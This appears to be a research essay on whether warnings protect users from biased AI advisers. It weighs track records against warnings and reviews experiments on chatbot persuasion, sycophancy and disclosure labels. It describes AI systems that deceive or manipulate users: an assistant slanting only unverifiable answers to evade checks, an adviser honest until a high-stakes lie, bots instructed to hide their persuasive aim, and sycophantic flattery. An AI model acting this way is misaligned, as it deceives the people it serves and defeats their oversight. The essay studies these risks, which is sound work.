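In Sah's experiments with working professionals, disclosure improved advice in professions where the norm was to put clients first and worsened it where the norm was to make a profit. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that a duty to disclose led some advisers to avoid conflicts altogether so that they could report having none. Their clients benefit without having to correct for a conflict of interest.

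Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the laboratory results favouring disclosure apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has come to believe in a sponsor's drug is not lying, so the patient has no obvious falsehood to notice. The objection is a good one, but the experiments with unfavourable results are also unrealistic, because their advisers were mostly students and passers-by with no professional duty to the client and no licence to lose.

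### Which of these effects could an AI adviser have?

Anchoring should apply in full. It affects people even when they believe a number is random, so it does not depend on having a human adviser. If the official reads that gas storage will save £400 million a year, that figure will probably influence her own estimate even if she suspects it is too high.

The panhandler effect should be weaker, because the assistant has no commission to lose. Its maker may have one, as Meta will on sales made through Muse, but few people would choose a more expensive flight as a favour to Meta. Insinuation anxiety should also be weaker, since people usually read an assistant's advice alone and can ignore it without explaining themselves. Some users are polite to chatbots, though, and might feel awkward if an assistant asked why they had rejected its suggestion. In an office, rejecting the assistant's advice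 can also offend a colleague. If the official's deputy chose the assistant and defends it in meetings, ignoring its briefing may look like a criticism of the deputy.

Her warning came from the security office, and she can decide at her own desk. These conditions resemble those in which Sah and colleagues found the least pressure to comply. If the warning fails, the more likely reasons are that she doesn't know how much to correct or that she can't easily do without the briefing.

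On the adviser's side, moral licensing would have to occur in the people who build and instruct the assistant. They may feel more comfortable with slanted advice once users have been notified to expect it. Something like strategic exaggeration could also happen without anyone intending it. If a disclosure makes users more cautious and the company adjusts its assistant to keep sales up, the assistant may become more forceful.

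A disclosure could also make an AI system seem more expert. A notice that an energy company helped train the assistant might lead the official to expect bias, or to conclude that the assistant knows a lot about gas.

The largest practical difference is how long it takes to get a second opinion. A patient may wait weeks to see another specialist, while the official can put the same question to another company's assistant in a minute and compare the answers. That would meet the requirement that both pieces of advice arrive together. She would still need to know that the second assistant was not biased, and two systems trained on much the same material could share a bias.

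## When is it reasonable to trust a good track record over a warning?

It can be reasonable to keep trusting a proven adviser after a warning. The warning is evidence that the adviser is biased, but a good track record is evidence against bias and can be much stronger. We can compare the two using Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

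The rule is simplest with odds. A 10% chance that an adviser is biased means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the adviser is biased, divided by the probability of seeing it if the adviser is unbiased. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the adviser is biased.

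### A worked example

Suppose the ministry official starts with a 10% chance that her assistant is biased. Suppose also that the security office would issue a warning about half of all biased assistants and, by mistake, about a tenth of unbiased ones. Its warning is then five times likelier if the assistant is biased, so the odds become

1/9 × 5 = 5/9,

which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. Even after a fairly reliable warning, the assistant is more likely to be sound than biased, because biased assistants were uncommon to begin with.

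Now she looks at the record. She has checked 100 of the assistant's answers, and 95 were right. If an unbiased assistant is right 95% of the time and a biased one 85%, each right answer multiplies the odds of bias by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Together they give

(0.85/0.95)⁹⁵ × (0.15/0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0063,

and the odds fall to 5/9 × 0.0063 ≈ 0.0035. The chance of bias is now about 0.35%. The record has swamped the warning, and it would have done so whichever came first. To bring her back to even odds, the warning would have to be about 1,400 times likelier with a biased assistant than with an unbiased one, and few security offices are that good.

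If she based the 10% on the assistant's year of good work, she has already used that evidence, and counting it again would be a mistake. Multiplying is also valid only if the 100 answers are independent, so 100 figures copied from one reliable spreadsheet should count for much less than 100 independent answers.

The result depends most on the 85%, which assumes that the bias causes mistakes in the answers she checked. Suppose the assistant slants only answers nobody can check, such as a forecast of gas prices in 2040 or a judgement about which option is more prudent. A biased assistant would then get about 95 of the checkable answers right, as an unbiased one would. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance of bias stays at 36% however many budget tables she checks.

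| If the assistant is biased | Answers checked | Chance of bias after the warning and the record |
|---|---|---|
| It is right 85% of the time on everything | 100, of which 95 right | 0.35% |
| It is right 85% of the time on everything | 20, of which 19 right | 17% |
| It is right 93% of the time on everything | 100, of which 95 right | 28% |
| It is right 85% of the time on gas storage and 95% on the rest | 100, of which 95 right, including both answers on gas storage | 31% |
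| It slants only what nobody can check | 100, of which 95 right | 36% |

An adviser's good record is evidence of trustworthiness only on questions where a biased adviser would have behaved differently. A patient whose doctor has made correct diagnoses for ten years has good reason to trust the next one, but has learned much less about whether the doctor, when two drugs work equally well, prescribes the one whose maker pays for conferences.

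Experts seem to know which of their statements clients can check. In an experiment in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some kinds of lie but not others. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

The official can reasonably believe that her assistant is sound and still have someone check the briefing, because even a small chance of bias can be expensive. If a wrong decision on the subsidy would waste £40 million, a 0.35% chance of it means an expected loss of £140,000. An independent review that costs £5,000 and would catch the slant one time in ten would save £14,000 on average, so it is worth paying for.

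### Advisers who save their lies

The example assumes that a biased adviser behaves the same way every day, but an adviser with something to gain might do better by being honest until a lie is worth telling. The economist Joel Sobel gave this idea its standard form in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which studied how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even an adviser with opposed interests has a reason to tell the truth for a while. At some point the adviser benefits from lying, and the best time to do so is when the client faces a decision important enough to be worth the loss of all later trust.

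The same reasoning also implies that reputation can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. A biased adviser who expects many more years of business may give good advice for most of them.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of this kind on students in Paris. On each of 20 turns, a sender knew whether a hidden number s was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it, true or false. The receiver chose a number a between 0 and 1 and then learned the truth. The payoffs were

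receiver: w × (1 − (a − s)²)

sender: w × (a − s)²

so the sender gained whatever the receiver lost. The weight w was 1 on every turn except the fifth, when it was 5. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and they knew that human senders lied about half the time overall.

A little over a quarter of the human senders, or about 22 in every 100 senders overall, told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth turn. Computers made up another 20 in every 100. A receiver who had heard four true messages should therefore have put the chance of a lie on the fifth turn at about half. On average, receivers chose numbers that implied a chance of about 29%, and the senders who waited until the fifth turn to lie earned more than the others.

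A receiver could apply Bayesian updating carefully and still trust a good record too much, by assuming the wrong kind of liar. If human senders lied at random half the time, a computer would be 2⁴ = 16 times as likely as a human to tell four truths in a row. After four truths, the odds that the sender is a computer would rise from 1/4 to 4, and the chance of a lie on the next turn would be only 10%. But a human who is waiting for the fifth turn to lie also tells the truth on the first four, so four truths are no evidence against that kind of sender. Of the receivers who had heard four truths, 57% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth turn. Another 24% grew more trusting and then turned cautious when the stakes rose, and they earned more.

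In some sessions, receivers also learned that the human senders profited from their mistakes. This is close to a warning of intent, but it made little difference in the first two games, when waiting to lie still earned senders more than other tactics. From the third game on, waiting no longer reliably earned more, so the warning seems to have helped once people had seen the trick. An official with one assistant and one gas-storage decision will not have earlier rounds to learn from.

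Students playing for a few euros are a weak guide to how often real advisers plan this way. Only 5% of senders used the tactic when the game ended straight after the fifth turn, a drop that Ettinger and Jehiel's theory does not explain. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) had already connected mistakes like the receivers' to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by a person's character and overlooking the situation. A receiver who hears four truths concludes that the sender is honest, when the sender may only have had little to gain from lying so far.

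A lie in this game exposes the sender for good, because the computers never lie. Real advisers also make honest mistakes, so a dishonest one can pass off a lie as a mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and market gurus whose private information is imperfect. They can mislead investors repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out, since each false tip might have been bad luck. In the worked example, a wrong answer also triples the odds of bias, but ten right answers cancel that increase.

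### How far a warning should move a rational client

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, took up the same game and worked out how a client should read advice from someone who may be biased in a known direction. Say the possible bias is in favour of the gas subsidy, and that before any advice the official thinks the subsidy equally likely to be good or bad. An honest adviser reports what the evidence suggests and is right with probability γ. A biased adviser always recommends the subsidy. If the official gives a probability λ that the adviser is honest, and this is the last advice she will get from it, then after a recommendation in favour she should believe that the subsidy is good with probability

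(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

With γ at 95%, her confidence in a recommendation for the subsidy should be 87% before the warning, when λ is 90%, and 71% after it, when λ is about 64%. So the warning should lower her confidence noticeably without reversing her view. In practice she might adjust less, since the clients in the coin and house experiments corrected too little for a bias they knew about. Her confidence in a recommendation against the subsidy should be 95% in both cases, because only an honest adviser would make it. However, the security office told her the topic of the bias but not its direction, so she can't tell which recommendation to discount.

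Morris mainly studied how suspicion affects an honest adviser. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. In his model, advice in the suspect direction damages an adviser's reputation even when it proves correct. An honest adviser who wants to be listened to in future therefore has a reason to advise against the suspect option even when she believes it is right. If future influence matters enough to her, her advice carries no information. A warning that everyone in the ministry knows about could have this effect on the official's human staff, who may argue against the subsidy to show that they are independent.

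### The case that people judge their sources well

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that listeners are not so easily misled, because people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation. They reason that other people often stand to gain by misleading us, yet we talk and listen all the time. If listening regularly left people worse off, they would have stopped, so they must adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

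The paper compares trust to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, and hardly think about it, but they all pay some attention to where the others are going, and more when someone behaves oddly. On this view, trust and vigilance go together. The theory that people believe by default and become critical only when something seems wrong doesn't easily explain how they would notice that something was wrong.

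Much of the evidence comes from children. Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before and who mean well, and by four they can predict that a dishonest person will give false information. Sperber and colleagues also argue that people don't automatically believe statements whose falsity would matter. They are answering well-known experiments by Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people believe whatever they read until they have time to reject it. Gilbert's participants learned statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each marked true or false by a signal. When distracted from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. But these statements had no bearing on their lives, and when Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.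 An official whose minister will act on the briefing likewise has every reason not to believe it automatically.

In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argued, against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, that people are honest largely because their listeners would catch them if they weren't. If he is right, a clean record deserves respect because it shows that an adviser has passed many checks. But it gives less reason to expect honesty on questions where the adviser faces no check, and Tergiman and Villeval found that people were less honest in such cases.

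According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that it has good information and intends to share it. A source can be both on one topic and neither on another. Their example is Joan, whom you can trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking trust this finely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead. In a study they cite by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited viewing time did (a correlation of .73).

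### What decides between the two views

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because vigilance can work on average and still fail badly in a rare case. Sobel's adviser is a rare case that someone has deliberately arranged. Which view applies to the official depends on a few facts about her assistant.

Whether to trust an AI adviser's track record over a warning depends partly on how narrow its bias is. Human bias usually comes with clues, because a person who wants something tends to want it across many conversations and has a job, friends or investments that others can find out about. An AI system can be slanted on gas storage and sound on everything else, for instance because its operator gave it an instruction about that one subject. After a year of good answers on other topics, an official who relies on it would be in the same position as someone advised by a patient liar, even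 if nobody had planned a long deception. If the slant comes from training data and affects everything the assistant writes about energy, her record of its work on energy is much better evidence.

Sycophancy can affect advice on many subjects, but an ordinary record shows little sign of it, because a sycophantic assistant and a candid one both agree with the official when she is right. If she was right in 90 of 100 exchanges, she can tell which kind she has only by checking whether it contradicted her in the other 10. The budget error it caught last year was her staff's mistake, so it is little evidence that the assistant would contradict her.

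The size of past decisions also matters if a person or company could be choosing when to slant the advice. Clients often give an adviser small matters first and larger ones later. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related model in which the decision-maker has the hidden bias. It found that stakes which grow over time support honest communication, because a biased party that reveals itself early has more to lose later. That incentive ends at the largest decision, because no bigger one follows. If the gas subsidy is the most valuable question the official has ever put to the assistant, 200 briefings on smaller questions are weak evidence that its advice on the subsidy can be trusted.

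All of this assumes that the adviser who earned the record is the one now giving the advice. A family doctor can change too, but rarely overnight. A company can replace the model behind an assistant, or rewrite its hidden instructions, while the name, the layout and the tone stay the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this has happened since the official made her checks, and that for a changed assistant she has only the warning to go on. Her chance of bias is then

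0.8 × 0.35% + 0.2 × 36% ≈ 7.5%,

about twenty times what the record alone suggested. Another thousand checks of the old assistant would hardly lower it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the change. She would learn more from finding out the date of the last update and checking a few dozen answers on gas storage given since then.

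## Do warnings reduce the influence of AI chatbots?

Some warnings do. When researchers told people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them, the chatbot changed their political opinions by up to half as much. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference. Warnings had much less effect, and perhaps none, on people who wanted a chatbot's help with choosing a book or thinking through a quarrel.

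Every experiment on warnings described below took place in a single session, in which people used an unfamiliar chatbot or read one AI-written message. The experiments are therefore more like the old studies of tape-recorded speeches than like the ministry official's year of working with her assistant.

### How persuasive chatbots have become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. People rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research.

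The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their own past conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

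The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied (r = .05).

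This is a problem for warnings that work through counterarguing. People who expect a biased speech can look for the weak point in its two or three arguments, but people who read 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them and apparently can't sense which ones are false.

Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An experiment that measures opinions only right after a chat therefore can't show how much lasting influence a warning prevents.

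### Labels that only identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that say who wrote a message. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short argument by GPT-4o for a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it.

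The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (margin of error −1.73 to 1.96). It reduced persuasion by 1.04 points compared with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only older readers seemed to respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

Two experiments found the same in live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed people the EU's badge for AI-generated content on a card before the chat and a text notice in a banner throughout it. Their results rule out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" and detected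 no effect on anything they measured.

Labels may fail to reduce persuasion partly because people already know they are dealing with an AI, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, however, only 31% of readers who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, compared with about 95% of those who saw the AI label. The label gave most readers new information, yet the message persuaded them just as much.

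A better explanation is the one suggested by the research on sponsored content, that identifying a source reveals nothing about what it wants.

Earlier results were less uniform. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, a label made little difference to how people rated messages that matched their personality. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, which is better evidence about influence than the ratings used in these two experiments.

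### Disclosing what the chatbot wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers had chosen policies on which an earlier AI had been relatively persuasive. They described the chat as outreach from a campaign. The bot used facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

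| What people saw | Average shift towards the bot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label plus the bot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The disclosure card read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the bot would argue for. It quoted the bot's instructions, with a note that these included hiding its goal. People had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version stayed above and below the chat. The researchers didn't tell the bot about the disclosure, so it couldn't adapt to it.

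After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (uncertainty range 4.4 to 9.2). That range is 35% to 73% of the 12.6-point shift among people who weren't warned. The effect size was 0.25, smaller than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for the older experiments, but the warning removed a similar share of the message's effect. The estimated shift was smaller with the disclosure for all 60 policies.

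People who saw the disclosure reported 0.49 points more counterarguing on a seven-point scale than those who saw only the label. They also found the chat more manipulative and felt colder towards the bot, but they were not reliably angrier. This fits the older evidence that counterarguing explains resistance better than reactance does. But the researchers asked about counterarguing after people had given their final opinions, so some may have been explaining a decision they had already made.

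People who saw the disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The identity label did not cause this reaction. An operator who honestly disclosed its methods would therefore face a backlash that a dishonest one could avoid.

Few companies would publish a chatbot's secret instructions, and the experiment can't show which part of the card mattered most. But a much vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a short paragraph about language models in general, explaining that the models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively.

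In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. Averaged over both experiments, warnings reduced the shift towards the chatbot's position by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%.

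The true share could be lower. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, so the same data also give

2.06 / 8.42 = 24%.

Orchinik and Rand got the higher figure by calculating a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaging them. The two methods weight the topics differently, and neither is clearly right.

Both figures could also be too low, because someone who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a milder one the next time, even without a conversation in between. Since the chatbot usually argued against people's starting views, this drift would look like persuasion, and no warning could prevent it. The warning seems to have removed at least a quarter of the persuasion and perhaps half.

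People who were warned trusted generative AI as a whole only 0.83 points less out of 100, a difference that could be chance. That is encouraging if the aim is to make users alert without putting them off AI. But neither experiment included a chatbot that gave balanced information, so they can't show whether warned people would also have resisted good advice.

### Shoppers who wanted a recommendation

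In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a warning on people looking for advice. In two studies, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest.

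| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them subtly and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

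The detection score is the percentage of the products a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly promotional chatbot without a warning thought it was biased. Those who did usually named books that were sponsored.

The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the chatbot's influence was about 41 points without the warning and 36 with it. The warning therefore removed about

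5.7 / 41.2 = 14%

of the influence. The standard errors in the paper imply a margin from roughly zero to 30%. Even the top of that range is below the 35% at the bottom of the range for the political intent disclosure, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why one worked so much better.

Salvi and colleagues tested the chatbot without a warning in January 2026 and the one with a warning in a second study in February. They did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Both studies recruited the same kind of people three weeks apart, so the two groups probably don't differ much, but the evidence is weaker than a single randomized experiment would provide.

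After choosing a book, people could swap it for $1, and about a third kept it. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, and let people decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. It fell by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points in the search engine group, a drop that could be due to chance.

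The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, even though they had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people took "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, and readers in an earlier experiment similarly took a blogger's payment as a sign of expertise.

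The labels may also have directed attention to the wrong books. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but the best predictors of whether someone chose one were the caveats and flat descriptions the chatbot gave the other books. A "Sponsored" label gives shoppers a reason to discount praise for that book, but not to ask whether the chatbot was unfair to an unlabelled one. The study did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so the way they described the other books may not have caused people's choices. Still, the result suggests that the official should read what her briefing says about the alternatives to gas storage as carefully as the case for the subsidy.

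### Warnings about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about sycophancy by having 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had reported that such conversations make people less willing to repair a relationship.

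One group saw no banner, a second saw the identity label, and a third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table shows effect sizes for both sycophancy warnings compared with no banner.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
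|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The first four effects are statistically reliable and the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influences them. The evidence for this is good in one respect, because the warning that mentioned harm had almost no effect on willingness to make amends, and any benefit was probably smaller than 0.1.

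The evidence is less clear on whether the warnings made people feel less in the right. The estimated effects were −0.08 and −0.09, nearly as large as the −0.11 for objectivity, and the margins of error for both extend to about −0.2. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, so the results don't rule out an effect that large. Everyone talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment also can't show how much of its influence remained after the warnings.

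In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between ratings and influence. Their 24 participants argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the researchers secretly passed these signals to the chatbot, which used them to adapt its tone. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale in these conversations.

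Halfway through the session, the researchers told everyone about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank to 0.33 points. But their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Everyone learned of the sensing at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the later conversations. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction in persuasion.

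### Why some warnings worked better than others

Warnings that name the chatbot's position don't consistently work better than general ones, even though they let people prepare. Preparation could explain Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, but it doesn't fit the other experiments. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, and a warning that also told some people which way the chatbot would argue reduced it by 3.50. The book labels identified exactly what the chatbot was promoting and still had little effect.

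Whether a warning names the chatbot's side may matter little when the chatbot reveals it in its first message. But a briefing can look neutral throughout, so its reader might never work out which way it leans. The general warning's success therefore gives the official only limited reassurance that a warning would work if it didn't say which way the advice leaned.

The results fit better with the idea that warnings work less well when people want the advice. The shoppers and the people with a conflict were looking for help, whereas the political chatbots argued for a position that nobody had asked them to defend. People lose nothing by ignoring a campaign's chatbot, but a shopper who ignores the recommendations has to search thousands of books alone. A warned shopper could also reasonably choose a sponsored book, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

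This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments differed in their topics, chatbots and measures as well as in whether people wanted advice. A proper test would give the same advice and warning to people who had asked for help and to people who had not.

Having an opposing view to defend seems to matter less than the older research suggested. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked better for people who had opposed the policy than for those who already leaned towards it. If that also holds for advice, the official could benefit from a warning even though she is undecided about the subsidy.

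Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot in the conflict experiment influenced people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for. Their warnings barely changed those feelings. They cite research showing that flattery can affect people who know it is insincere. A warning could make someone doubt a statistic, but it is harder to see how it could make a sympathetic reply feel less sympathetic.

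Political persuasion appears to depend more on information. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed and shortened the AI's messages, people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Warnings might therefore reduce the influence of arguments but not of sympathy. But this can't explain the book results, since those chatbots influenced people largely through how they described the products. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't test whether feeling understood caused their participants to feel more in the right.

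Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured influence. An opinion scale can register changes too small to alter a choice. Suppose a shopper would rate a sponsored book 60 and its best rival 65, and the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored book to 80. If a warning halves the effect of the praise, the rating falls to 70. The warning would look effective on the opinion scale, but the shopper would still pick the sponsored book.

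Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which chatbots asked people to support real petitions. The chatbots raised signing by more than 10 percentage points, but the kinds of conversation that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. A warning that protects people's opinions might therefore have less effect on their actions, or possibly more.

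The choice of measure can't fully explain the results either. Ibrahim and colleagues used seven-point ratings, which could have picked up small changes, and still found that warnings had little effect on people's sense of being in the right or on making amends. This slightly favours the explanation that people wanted the advice they got.

### Training people before they meet a chatbot

A longer lesson may help where a short warning fails. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate good answers and learn which replies earn a reward. Some examples show how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personalised persuasion.

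The researchers gave the tutorial to 141 people, while 133 others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or helped them book a hotel while favouring "featured" hotels. The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot succeeded by 42%. If the chatbot succeeded with half of the video group, for example, it would succeed with about 37% of the tutorial group.

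This result is the best sign so far that preparation can affect choices as well as opinions, including in a task where people wanted a recommendation. But the margin of error runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds, and the study was too small to establish an effect for hotels alone. People were also somewhat less likely to give to the charity, so the tutorial may have made them warier of good requests too. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

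In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people to ask better questions. The 60 participants ranked items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When people mentioned their own rankings, their mistakes spread into the AI's advice and made both the advice and the final answers worse. Training about sycophancy reduced how often the AI copied a wrong ranking, but it didn't stop the mistakes from spreading.

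The official could apply this by asking the assistant for the costs and benefits of gas storage before revealing what she thinks. Unlike a warning, this changes what the assistant writes, so it doesn't rely on her noticing a slant afterwards. It would help against sycophancy but not against an operator's instruction to favour the subsidy.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, AI agents and similar systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This is the kind of notice that has had the least effect on persuasion. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction. No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would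 find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly.

The duty covers only direct, two-way exchanges. It doesn't apply to an AI that works in the background or reaches people through a human intermediary. Article 50 also has separate rules for AI-generated content:

- Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
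- Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos of existing people, places or events.
- They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it.
- They must tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

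Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission expects the rules to help people recognise AI and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Labels can prevent people from mistaking an AI for a human, but the experiments give little reason to expect labels to reduce persuasion by a chatbot that people already recognise as an AI.

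If the official worked in an EU ministry, she would learn almost nothing from the disclosures that Article 50 requires. She already knows that the assistant is an AI, and the public-interest label doesn't apply to an unpublished internal briefing. The chatbot notice would not reveal a commercial interest in gas storage or an instruction to favour the subsidy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they target people using personal data, to explain how they chose their audience. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to disclose its goal and instructions, in addition to the identity label. They want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could lie about its aims. An audit of instructions would still miss a slant that came from training data.

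## How long does a warning last in continuing use?

A warning about a message probably becomes much less effective within a few weeks unless someone repeats it. The evidence comes mainly from studies of false news stories and messages from strangers. The ministry official read the suspect briefing the morning after her warning, but she will still be using the assistant in March, when gas storage comes up again.

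### The sleeper effect

People sometimes dismiss a message at first and find it more persuasive later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It begins with a discounting cue, a reason to doubt the message, such as news that its source is unreliable. As the weeks pass, people still remember the arguments but stop connecting them with the cue.

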